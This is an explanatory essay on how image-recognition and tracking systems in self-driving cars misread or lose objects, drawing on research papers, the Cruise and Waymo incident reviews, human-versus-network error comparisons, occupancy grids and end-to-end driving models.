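Labels can change even when a person would see no difference between two images. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six image-recognition networks, now long superseded, on 1,000 photographs. In one test they cropped a square from each photograph, then moved the crop diagonally by one pixel. The networks they list changed their top label for between 5 and 14 per cent of the photographs. The rate rose to between 11 and 29 per cent in another test, where they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. Small pictures on black backgrounds are unusual, so the first test is a better guide to ordinary images.

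Azulay and Weiss trace part of the problem to the way these networks shrink an image. Suppose one unit responds only when the hub of a wheel is exactly at its centre, and the next layer keeps only the results from even-numbered pixels. That layer receives a response to a hub at pixel 100 but not to one at pixel 101. Repeated shrinking makes this worse, and classifiers that used only the early layers changed their answers less often. Training on shifted copies of images helped mainly with pictures similar to those in the training set.

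Real video causes larger changes than a one-pixel shift. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 3,139 video frames for *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, with a median of 20 neighbours per frame from within about 0.3 seconds. Human reviewers removed any neighbour that looked noticeably different. In one example, a detector recognised a fox in one frame and called it a sheep in a nearby frame.

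The researchers scored 45 classifiers on the original frames, then on the worst-scoring frame in each set. Median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one collection and 10 on the other. For three object detectors, a combined score for finding and naming objects fell by a median of 14 points. Scoring the worst frame is deliberately harsh, since one wrong label among about twenty right ones counts as a failure. A tracker that stored the other labels could ignore the wrong one.

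Recent measurements suggest that changing labels are still a problem, although none comes from a production car. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested three published traffic-sign recognition systems on driving video. The systems' detection scores were 20 to 30 percentage points lower than on still images. Flicker explains only part of the drop, because signs in video are also often small, blurred or partly hidden.

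*Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured label changes in drone footage. Between one sampled frame and the next, 16 to 29 per cent of pixels changed category, depending on the method. The camera's movement over the ground caused some of these changes. When the researchers corrected for that movement with one of the methods, the average across five scenes fell only from 30 to 26 per cent, so most of the changes had another cause.

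### Pooling labels over several frames

A tracker can combine an object's labels instead of using only the latest one. Suppose an object is equally likely to be a bicycle or a vehicle, and the label in each frame is right 60 per cent of the time. A "bicycle" label is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the object is a bicycle as it is if the object is a vehicle. Each "bicycle" label therefore multiplies the odds that the object is a bicycle by 1.5, and each "vehicle" label divides them by 1.5.

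For the sequence bicycle, vehicle, bicycle, bicycle, the odds are

1.5 × (1/1.5) × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

Odds of 2.25 to 1 correspond to a probability of 2.25/3.25, or 69 per cent. The single "vehicle" label lowers the probability of a bicycle, but the evidence from the other three frames still counts.

Mishra and colleagues use a simpler form of pooling. Their system stores the last five labels for each tracked sign and reports the most frequent. If that label appears often enough and with high enough average confidence, the system locks it and then changes it only on strong contrary evidence. The method raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points over labelling each frame separately. But a locked label is also hard to change when it is wrong.

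The odds calculation assumes that each frame is independent evidence. Ten "vehicle" labels in a row would then give odds of 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, or a probability of 98 per cent. But if the object is a bicycle with large bags on both sides that make it look like a vehicle from behind, the network will probably make the same mistake in all ten frames. If the frames share their errors completely, ten provide no more evidence than one, and the probability is still only 60 per cent.

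Results from Shankar and colleagues show that errors in neighbouring frames are strongly related. One of their networks, further trained on video, was right on 80.8 per cent of the original frames. If its errors were unrelated, it would label all of twenty neighbouring frames correctly only about 1 per cent of the time, but it labelled every frame correctly in 65.7 per cent of the sets. Pooling labels across frames can therefore correct an occasional wrong label, but it does little when the network misreads an object throughout.

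A faster camera doesn't make detection more stable. *PaniCar* (2025) describes filming a parked car with flashing emergency lights in the dark, at rates from 24 to 120 frames per second. A widely used detector's confidence scores for the car covered the same range at every rate. The extra frames probably caught the same flashes and so added little new evidence. A label deserves more weight if it persists as the camera gets closer and views the object from another side than if it repeats ten times from one position.

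### Objects that go out of sight

When a pedestrian walks behind a parked van, the system stops detecting her, but she may still step out in front of the car. Psychologists use the term "object permanence" for the knowledge that hidden things continue to exist, and engineers have borrowed it. *Learning to Track with Object Permanence* (Tokmakov, Li, Burgard and Gaidon, 2021) treats it as something a tracker can learn.

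The usual tracker follows a hidden pedestrian crudely, by repeating the prediction step without any correction, so the error grows. If its estimate of her speed was off by 0.3 metres per second, its estimate of her position will be off by 1.2 metres after four seconds. If the tracker accepts only detections within one metre of its prediction, it will treat her as a new person with no history when she reappears.

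Trackers can also lose a vehicle's identity in drone footage of traffic when something hides it. In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking* (2026), a tracker that stored vehicles' appearance as well as using motion and overlap kept the identities of four vehicles that passed behind objects such as a tree and a van. It gave a new identity to one that was hidden for 50 frames (1.7 seconds at 30 frames per second). In one of two videos with a bridge, three well-known trackers gave new identities to all three vehicles that passed under it. Trackers that relied only on motion and overlap failed because the vehicles often reappeared too far from their predicted positions.

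Accepting detections from further away would help, but the tracker might then match the hidden pedestrian to somebody else who steps out from behind the van. Keeping her track for longer is also risky, because the car may brake for her after she has turned back or got into the van. The driver would experience this as phantom braking.

A tracker can also recover a hidden object without preserving its identity. *Occlusion-Aware Multi-Object Tracking via Expected Probability of Detection* (2025) reports that one tracker handled hidden pedestrians but had the most identity switches in two test videos. *FC-Track* (2026) measures how many frames each switch lasts, because a brief error damages an object's history less than a long one.

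Some networks learn to predict how an object moves while it is hidden, instead of assuming that it continues in a straight line. In *Learning Object Permanence from Videos via Latent Imaginations* (2023), one such network kept track of objects the whole time they were hidden, while the two it was compared with did not. The test used 35 computer-generated videos, which are far simpler than street scenes.

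### The pedestrian that Cruise's car lost

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres. Cruise (2024) published a technical review by Exponent, an engineering firm it had hired. Exponent relied on Cruise's data, and the public version omits many technical details, but it clearly explains how the system lost track of the pedestrian.

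Tracking worked for most of the encounter. Lidar detected her 38.3 seconds before the Cruise car hit her. The system correctly labelled her a pedestrian and followed her under one identity number as she crossed the car's lane and paused in the next one. She still had the same label and number when the Nissan hit her, 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did.

Within a second, both the label and the track became intermittent. Koopman (2024), citing Exponent's review in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, puts the loss of the track at 2.0 seconds before impact. At this time, the Nissan was carrying her on its bonnet and then its roof. The system had estimated her speed at 2.6 mph, but the Nissan was travelling at about 22 mph, so a constant-speed prediction would have been wrong by more than eight metres after one second. That error may explain why the system lost her, but this is an inference, because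 the public version doesn't describe how the tracker matched detections.

The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact. The system last labeled her correctly as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. By then it was detecting an unknown object that it could not track accurately. It also detected occupied space ahead, which made it steer and brake 0.25 seconds before impact. According to the review, the car had to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting her. Losing track of her may therefore have kept the car from stopping in time, although even a tracker that had followed her while she was on the Nissan might not have predicted where she would fall.

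The lost track more clearly caused harm after the impact. Just before the car hit her, only her raised leg was in the lidar's view. The software that located the impact used the latest track, which put her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore recorded a side impact, which called for pulling over instead of an emergency stop. A map error also contributed, because the system did not recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane. The car moved off again less than a tenth of a second after stopping. Her legs were in a camera's view throughout, and the system detected them briefly but never labelled or tracked them.

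Exponent concluded that the intermittent labels did not contribute to this second movement, because after a collision the system treated everything except vehicles as it would a pedestrian. The inaccurate track did contribute. Better classification alone would not have kept the car still. The system needed to keep a record that a person had just been in front of the car, and to stay stopped until it had located her.

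### The pickup that two Waymo cars hit

In Phoenix on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A driverless Waymo car hit the pickup from behind. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both impacts were at low relative speed, and nobody was hurt.

Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) reports that the software incorrectly predicted the pickup's movement because of a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two trucks. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the pickup was not following directly behind the tow truck, but gives no cause for the wrong prediction. Neither document mentions a wrong label or a lost track.

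Judging from outside the company, the most likely explanation is that the software expected the pickup to move in the direction its body pointed, as vehicles on their own wheels normally do. Suppose the pickup was moving straight along the road at 10 metres per second, with its body turned 20 degrees. A prediction based on the body's direction would put it 3.4 metres to the side after one second and 6.8 metres after two, well clear of the Waymo car's lane. The constant-speed equations, using only its past positions, would have predicted no sideways movement.

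If that is what happened, the tracker's errors could have revealed the problem. The difference r between the predicted and detected positions would have been large at every step and always in the same direction. Random errors average out over time, so a persistent difference suggests that the assumption behind the prediction is wrong and that the software should rely more on the movement it has measured.

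The second collision shows that separate cars can share an error, just as neighbouring frames can. The second car approached the pickup separately, with its own sensors, and still hit it. Waymo's recall covered 444 vehicles with the affected software, and any of them might have done the same. Waymo began installing a corrected version nine days after the collisions and had updated every car by 12 January 2024.

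## How these errors compare with people's

People also misread lights, planets and traffic, sometimes with serious results, so it is too strong to claim that no person would take the moon for a traffic light or stop for a sign on a billboard. People and networks may still fail on different scenes and for different reasons. Researchers have tested this by giving both the same pictures.

### Shape, texture and background

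In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one category of object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 categories. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. Four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, classified the same 1,280 images.

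The researchers then calculated each observer's shape bias:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Shape bias is the share of answers that matched the shape, out of those that matched either the shape or the texture. It was 95.9 per cent for people and between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent for the networks. ResNet-50, a standard network in this kind of research, scored 22.1 per cent and usually classified the cat with elephant-skin texture as an elephant.

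Texture is enough to classify most ordinary photographs, so training on them did little to make the networks learn whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues showed this with a network that could only examine patches of 9 by 9 pixels, which still ranked the right category in its top five for 70 per cent of ImageNet photographs. They also retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with every photograph redrawn in the style of a randomly chosen painting. Its shape bias rose to 81 per cent, so the bias towards texture came mainly from the training images rather than the network's design.

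*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) argues that the original test was unfair to the networks. The borrowed texture covered the background as well as the object, so it took up more of the image than the shape did. The texture also contained small shapes, a problem that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) illustrates with further examples. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons of the categories, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

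Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when smoothing removed most of the texture. It kept 83 per cent when the researchers cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them, which breaks up the object's outline. With 36 smaller squares, which also break up parts such as a wheel or an ear, it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. The older network therefore seems to have depended more on small pieces of shape than on texture.

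Modern training raised the same network's figure from 28 to 62 per cent, and a newer design, ConvNeXt V2, reached 65 per cent. A ResNet-50 already classified most of the photographs confidently, so these results apply to easy images. Among the models Burgert and colleagues tested, those trained on pictures together with text came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) likewise reports that training image networks with language as well makes them rely less on texture and more on shape.

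The older networks had learned a shortcut, whether they relied on texture or on fragments of shape, and Tesla's 2020 software may have done the same with colour. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows how easily this happens, using a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new drawings with the same layout, but no better than guessing when the positions changed. It had learned to tell the objects apart by position, and nothing in its training images indicated that it should use shape instead.

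Backgrounds can become shortcuts in the same way. Networks have failed to recognise cows on a beach, and one labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. People also recognise an object faster in its usual setting, but according to Geirhos and colleagues, they are much less affected than networks when that setting is missing. Animals can take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle differences in colour, until the experimenters realised that the rats were smelling the paint. The story rests on a colleague's recollection, but it shows how a test can give a misleading picture of an animal's abilities as well as a network's.

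### Familiar objects in strange positions

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested a well-known network, Inception-v3, on objects that a driving system might meet. They used detailed three-dimensional models of 20 vehicles and 10 street items, including a school bus and a traffic light, to generate pictures from many angles. The network labelled 83 per cent of the ordinary views correctly, but with random positions and rotations the figure for the median object was 3 per cent. In some cases, turning the object by eight to ten degrees made a correct label wrong.

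The 3 per cent figure overstates the problem on a road, because the random positions include buses that are upside down or so close that they fill the view, and a car rarely meets either. But it may meet an overturned vehicle just after a crash, when recognising it matters a great deal. Alcorn and colleagues found real photographs of such scenes that the network also got wrong. They didn't measure how well people would do on the generated pictures.

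In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested people and image-recognition networks on pictures of 51 objects, shown upright and rotated against a blank background. Each picture had two possible labels, so guessing would score 50 per cent. People given unlimited viewing time took about two seconds and were right on 98.9 per cent of the rotated objects. Five networks averaged 99.6 per cent on the upright objects but only 67.1 per cent on the rotated ones.

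The selection of pictures accounts for part of this gap. Nearly half the rotated views were ones that a sixth network had got wrong, and networks tend to fail on the same things. On the remaining views, the five networks averaged 80 per cent accuracy, and people were still almost perfect.

Ollikka and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 97.7 per cent on the rotated objects, about the same as people, while GPT-4o scored 84.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5. Newer models have since replaced all three. Gemini's result shows that neural networks don't inevitably struggle with rotated objects, though nobody outside Google knows whether its success came from its training data or its design.

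People can recognise objects in unusual poses, but they need more time to do so. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) cites an older finding that the time people take to recognise an everyday object increases in proportion to how far it is turned from upright. It is hard to give networks the same ability by training them on more examples, because they would need a very large number of pictures of objects in odd positions. When Alcorn and colleagues trained a network on poses of their 30 objects that had caused errors, it did not get much better at recognising other objects of the same kinds.

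Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, pasted an upright elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. In many positions a leading object detector missed the elephant, and in one it labelled the elephant a chair. It also stopped detecting some of the other objects in the room and changed the labels of others, including some that the elephant wasn't touching.

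To measure how common these effects were, the researchers slid pasted objects across 29 images in steps of five pixels. In 20.6 per cent of positions, the detector's boxes and labels for the original objects no longer matched well. Much of this happened because the pasted object covered part of the scene, and the figure was 4.5 per cent when it covered none of the original objects. Cut-out objects also have unnaturally sharp edges, which may have confused the detectors in a way that a real elephant would not.

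In another test, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. When the researchers blacked out everything except the cat, the label became "cat", and when they filled the area outside the cat's box with random noise, it became "dog". The cat's own pixels were the same each time, so the detector must have been using pixels from around it, which may be how one object can affect the label of another. Rosenfeld and colleagues note that people can recognise objects out of context, though they again need more time.

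*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares a decade of models that describe photographs in words and finds that newer models make fewer mistaken identifications, though some remain. In one photograph, a Gemini model correctly reported a gun but mistook a lamp for a second one.

### Measuring shared mistakes

Two observers can be equally accurate and still fail on completely different images. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore introduced a measure called error consistency, which compares two observers image by image. It starts with c_obs, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong. Some agreement would occur by chance. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

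c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ, is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person gets 90 of 100 images right and a network gets 80 right. By chance alone, they should agree on 74 images (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74). If both are right on 76 and both wrong on 6, they agree on 82, and κ is (0.82 − 0.74)/0.26, or about 0.31. If they had agreed on only 74, κ would be zero.

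*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ for two equally accurate observers as the share of answers that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce their agreement. When their accuracies differ, κ cannot reach 1. In the example, even if the network failed on every image the person got wrong, the two would agree on 90 images and κ would be only 0.62. A very accurate network can therefore score low partly because it makes too few mistakes to match the person's.

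Another limitation is that κ ignores what the wrong answers were, as *Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (2021) points out. If a person calls a stretcher a bed and a network calls it a matchstick, κ counts that as agreement.

On the images with conflicting shape and texture, Geirhos and colleagues found an average κ of 0.331 between pairs of people, but only 0.068 between people and ResNet-50. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 0.080, so several years of progress in accuracy had not made networks' errors more like people's. The networks' errors were far more similar to each other, with a κ of 0.711 between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the brain's visual system.

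More recent figures are higher, though the images differ. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for people and current vision models on heavily distorted images. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes and compared them with ten people who had glimpsed the same silhouettes in the earlier texture research. The table gives some of the results.

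| Observer | Silhouettes recognised | κ with people |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.315 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.510 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.389 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 0.372 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.319 |

Of the 45 models, 34 recognised more silhouettes than people did, but only four were as consistent with people as people were with each other. Newer models were not reliably more like people. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Opus 4.6, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored about the same as ResNet-50, a design from 2015.

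Eighty images are too few to rank the models reliably. Klein and colleagues calculate that even with 400 images, the margin of uncertainty around a κ value spans about 0.2, which is the difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. When they reanalysed two well-known comparisons, they still found a general gap between people and machines, but could not confirm many of the differences between models. The silhouettes have also been public for years, so some of the models may have been trained on them. Still, a few of the 45 models, none of which is a driving system, now seem to misidentify the same silhouettes that people do. None of the networks tested in 2020 came close to matching people's errors in this way on the conflicting images.

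### Lights, planets and motorcycles

People's misreadings on the road are harder to count than answers in an experiment, but some are well known. One is what traffic engineers call a sun phantom, an unlit traffic light that looks lit. In an older signal, a lamp sits in front of a curved reflector and behind a coloured lens. When the sun is low and behind the driver, its light can enter the lens, bounce off the reflector and come back out coloured. Visors over the lenses reduce the effect, and so do LED signals, which don't need a large reflector.

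In a sun phantom, unlike the moon error, coloured light does come from the signal. A camera in the driver's position would receive the same light, and a network might well make the same mistake. A person can sometimes catch the mistake by noticing that two colours seem to be lit at once or that the cross traffic is moving.

The best-documented case of a person mistaking a light in the sky for something else comes from aviation. On the night of 14 January 2011, an Air Canada Boeing 767 was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Zurich while a US Air Force transport plane approached 1,000 feet below it. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's investigation report, the first officer had just woken from a nap of about 75 minutes and initially mistook Venus for the other aircraft. The captain repeated where the other plane was. When the first officer then saw it, it seemed to be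 above them and descending towards them, so the first officer pushed the nose down. The captain pulled it back up. Fourteen passengers and two flight attendants were injured.

According to the Board, the dive was a response to a real aircraft whose height the first officer had misjudged. The captain had already corrected the earlier mistake about Venus, which many headlines gave as the reason for the dive. The Board attributed the misjudgement of height to sleep inertia, the confusion that follows sudden waking. The case shows that a trained person can confuse a planet with a nearby light, but under conditions that would not apply to an alert driver at dusk.

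Drivers who pull out in front of a motorcycle often say they looked but didn't see it. *Allocating Attention to Detect Motorcycles* (Pammer, Sabadas and Lentern, 2018) studied this with photographs of road scenes taken from a driver's position. Participants judged whether each scene was safe, and the last photograph contained an unexpected motorcycle or taxi. About two-thirds of those shown the motorcycle missed it, compared with just under a third of those shown the taxi. The study had only 56 participants, and they were not driving, so the exact rates may not apply on the road. The difference suggests that people tend to overlook what they don't expect, even when it is in plain view.

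In the terms used for driving systems, failing to notice a motorcycle is a false negative, not a misreading. It still belongs in the comparison because a camera with a good detector should make this error less often than a person. The detector processes the whole image every time, while a person's attention can wander.

### What people see in a hurry

The difference between people and networks shrinks when people have very little time to look. When Ollikka and colleagues showed the rotated objects for only 40 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, people's accuracy fell from 98.9 to 69.8 per cent, close to the networks' 67.1 per cent. At 150 milliseconds, people's accuracy was 88.4 per cent.

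The networks and hurried people still made different errors. The five networks scored 54.2 per cent on the views that the sixth network had got wrong and 80 per cent on the rest, while hurried people found the two groups about equally hard. Networks took a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, but hurried people tended to get it right. Hurried people had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, which has a similar outline, and the networks did not. From a small number of examples, Ollikka and colleagues infer that hurried people rely on overall structure and networks on detail.

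In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that a group of neural networks would misclassify them, for instance by labelling a cat as a dog. They then showed the photographs to people for less than a tenth of a second. People made more errors on the altered photographs than on the originals. They also made more errors than on control photographs with the same alteration applied upside down, so the extra errors did not come simply from adding noise to the image.

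In another part of the experiment, the picture showed neither of the two animals people could choose from, and they still chose the one the alteration was meant to suggest more often than chance. But the effect was modest, and people with time to look were not misled. The alterations were also strong enough to see, and some may have actually made a cat look more like a dog, by blurring an edge or adding something like fur. In that case the experiment shows that people and networks share some useful cues, but it is little evidence of whether people share the networks' strangest errors.

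Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people pictures that look like patterns or static but that neural networks confidently label as objects. Participants had plenty of time to guess which label a machine would give. When they chose between the machine's label and another taken at random from the set, they picked the machine's label about three times in four, compared with one in two by chance.

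In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) argue that this result depended heavily on which labels people could choose from. If a pattern of yellow and black stripes comes with the labels "school bus" and "penguin", anyone can pick "school bus" without seeing a bus. When they offered more plausible wrong labels, agreement with the machine dropped to near chance for many of the pictures. The result is also a weak basis for comparing errors, because people can predict that a machine will say "school bus" without believing that a school bus is there. Similarly, a driver can see why the moon might be taken for a yellow light without slowing down for it.

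### Where the errors differ

People and networks still tend to fail on different scenes. People do badly when they are tired, distracted or surprised, or get only a glimpse. The networks in these experiments did badly when a familiar object had an unusual surface, position or background, even in a sharp, well-lit picture. The difference is smaller than in 2018, since Gemini matched people on rotated objects and a few models now match them on silhouettes. Some scenes fool both people and networks, and a sun phantom could be one of them because its cause is in the light itself.

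A second possible difference is whether a longer look corrects the error. For people it often does, as the rise from 69.8 to 98.9 per cent shows. An ordinary image-recognition network does a fixed amount of calculation and gives the same answer to the same picture however long it is shown. A moving car gets new views as well as more time, but Jordan Nelson's screen still showed the moon as a traffic light thirteen times. A longer look doesn't always correct people either. The first officer over the Atlantic looked again and made a new mistake, which the captain had to correct. So this difference depends on what an observer does with the extra views. A driving system that tracked the moon and compared its apparent size from moment to moment could also correct itself.

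Errors can recur at the same place for both people and driving systems. A sun phantom may fool one driver after another at the same junction on the same autumn afternoons. But a driver who has once braked for Andy Weedman's billboard will probably recognise it the next day, and Weedman worked out the cause after a few drives. His car kept stopping, because a network's weights stay frozen until the manufacturer changes them. Designers can compensate by supplementing the network with a memory of places, as Tesla planned to do with its list of harmless radar echoes.

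The evidence is strongest for the last difference, that machines share their errors much more than people do. Almost all of the poses on which Inception-v3 failed also defeated two other networks trained on the same photographs, and 75.5 per cent of them defeated a detector trained on a different collection. Error consistency gives a rough idea of what this means. Suppose two equally accurate observers each fail on 5 per cent of images, and the first has just failed on one. Using the interpretation of κ as copied answers, the chance that the second fails on it too is

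κ + (1 − κ) × 0.05

With the value of 0.331 for two people, this gives 36 per cent, and with 0.711 for two different networks, it gives 73 per cent. These percentages are only an illustration, because both values come from artificial images, but two cars running the same software should be even more alike than two different networks.

Two cars' errors would not be identical, because no two cars see a scene from exactly the same position, and Azulay and Weiss found that moving an image by one pixel can change a network's answer. A brief flicker in one car may therefore not appear in the next. An error with a steady cause is more likely to affect both, as when two Waymo cars hit the same towed pickup within minutes of each other.

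Sharing errors doesn't by itself make a fleet more dangerous on average. If each of 1,000 human drivers has a 1 per cent chance of misreading any scene, about ten of them will misread each one. If 1,000 identical cars misread one scene in a hundred, all of them will misread that scene and none will misread the other 99. The total number of errors is the same, but the cars' errors are concentrated, so one badly placed billboard could stop a whole fleet. Concentrated errors are also easier to find and remove. Waymo had corrected the software in all its cars about a month after the collisions, while each human driver has to learn about a sun phantom separately.

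## Driving without object labels

Uber's software measured Elaine Herzberg's position for about five seconds, but it relied on a label to predict where she would go. Two kinds of design depend less on labels. An occupancy grid records which parts of space are filled without identifying what fills them. An end-to-end network computes a driving path or command directly from sensor data.

### From camera images to filled cells

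To build an occupancy grid, the software divides the space around the car into small boxes called cells. If each cell is half a metre across, a grid that reaches 80 metres ahead, 20 metres to each side and 4 metres up has 160 × 80 × 8 = 102,400 cells. A network estimates the probability that each cell contains something solid.

Software can assign lidar points to cells directly, but a camera pixel gives only a direction. A brown pixel could come from a surface in any of the cells along that line of sight, so the network compares images from several cameras, or several frames from a moving car. The lines of sight to the same brown patch cross at the surface. If the views are too similar to give a clear crossing point, the network has to rely on learned visual cues. To train the network, the developers need to know which cells were occupied in a recorded scene. They can work this out from lidar,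 or from many frames of the same place, without naming any objects.

Suppose a wardrobe two metres long, one metre wide and half a metre high has fallen off a lorry and is lying across the lane. A classifier trained on vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles may treat it as background. In a grid of half-metre cells, it fills 4 × 2 × 1 = 8 cells. The planner checks the cells that the car's body would pass through and brakes because the wardrobe occupies some of them. Cruise's car in San Francisco similarly braked for occupied space after losing track of the pedestrian, though far too late.

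A grid showing only the present moment would not have saved Herzberg, because by the time she was in the car's path, the car could not stop within Uber's braking limits. The software would also have needed to estimate how fast the contents of each cell were moving. At 1.7 metres per second, she would have moved about 14 cells sideways in 4.2 seconds, into the car's lane.

A grid does not eliminate distance errors either. If the network mistakes a bridge's shadow for something standing on the road, it will mark the cells above the shadow as occupied, and the car will brake. A painted wall can cause the opposite error, because a network that estimates distance from the picture will leave the wall's cells empty.

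### Signals, pictures and plastic bags

A traffic light fills the same grid cells whether it is red or green, so a car that used only the grid would drive through a red light if the junction beyond it were empty. The car also needs a classifier to read the signal, so it can still misread a light.

The grid could still help check the classifier. The moon fills no cells within 80 metres of the car, so a system that required something solid at each signal's estimated position could reject it, much as a system with mapped signal positions would. This check works only within the grid's range, and a coarse grid could miss a real signal because signals are small.

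The grid would help less with Andy Weedman's billboard. It would contain a large flat panel beside the road, with the pictured stop sign somewhere on the panel's surface. But the stop sign on the side of a school bus is also close to a large flat surface, and drivers have to obey it. To tell the two signs apart, a driving system needs information about what the surfaces are.

Labels also help a car determine what it can safely ignore. A plastic bag and a concrete block may fill the same grid cells, and a car that stops hard for the bag may surprise the driver behind. Passengers would probably call the stop phantom braking, but it isn't a misreading, because the grid correctly marked the cells as occupied.

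### What Tesla changed in Smart Summon

Tesla has used both an occupancy network and object detection in Actually Smart Summon, a feature that moves a car through a car park while its owner supervises from a phone. NHTSA opened an investigation into the feature in January 2025 and closed it on 3 April 2026. NHTSA's closing summary, *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026), lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars. Nobody was hurt, and a fraction of 1 per cent of sessions led to an incident.

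The cars most often hit parking gates, neighbouring parked cars and short bollards. An occupancy grid seems well suited to these, because the car has to avoid them whatever they are. But a gate arm 10 centimetres thick and high would fill only a twenty-fifth of the cross-section of a half-metre cell. Cells 10 centimetres across would capture it much better, though the same space would need 125 times as many.

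In one incident, a car failed to yield to a gate arm at a garage exit, and the person using the app did not stop the car. On 6 February 2025, Tesla released an update with what NHTSA calls a "high-fidelity occupancy determination network", intended to improve how the car reacts to moving gates. On 20 November, another update added object detections from a separate neural network.

So more than nine months after the occupancy update, Tesla still saw some benefit in detecting specific types of object. One possible reason is that a grid shows where a gate arm is now, while a detector that recognises a raised gate lets the planner account for the arm coming down. This is an inference, because the summary doesn't explain the second update. It also doesn't compare the number of incidents before and after each update. NHTSA closed the case because incidents were rare and minor, so the closure is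 weak evidence that either network worked. Better perception might not have prevented every crash, since the app did not always give its users a complete view around the car.

### Learning from recorded driving

An end-to-end network can learn to drive without anyone labelling objects or filled cells. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on its driving model of that name, contrasts this approach with the older modular one, in which engineers design what perception passes to prediction and what prediction passes to planning. An end-to-end network learns all these stages together.

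The simplest way to train a driving model without object labels is to have it copy human drivers. A recording contains the camera images up to some moment and the path the driver took over the next few seconds. Training adjusts the weights as it does for a classifier, but the right answer is the driver's path instead of an annotator's label. In NVIDIA's model, a path is 64 points a tenth of a second apart.

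Training a network on recordings of human driving could remove the moon error without anyone noticing that it existed. Human drivers don't slow down for the moon, so training on any recording with a low moon in it would penalise a network that did. The same is true of Weedman's billboard if enough recordings include it or similar ones, and the network doesn't need a category for billboards.

End-to-end driving systems are weakest in rare scenes. Suppose an overturned lorry appears in one recording out of 100,000, and the network's path there is wrong by 10 metres. If training averages the error over all recordings, this mistake adds only a tenth of a millimetre to the average. Making every ordinary path one centimetre more accurate would reduce the average about a hundred times as much as correcting this mistake. Developers can collect more rare recordings or count them more heavily, but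 they first have to think of what to look for. *Alpamayo-R1* describes current end-to-end systems as fragile in rare, dangerous situations.

Training a network to copy human drivers also encourages shortcuts. Most drivers usually keep doing what they were doing a second ago, so a network can predict their paths quite well from the car's recent speed and direction. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Song and colleagues trained driving models with different kinds of information left out. The models could still plan well without any images, but planned worse without their text inputs. A good average score is therefore weak evidence that a model is using its cameras properly.

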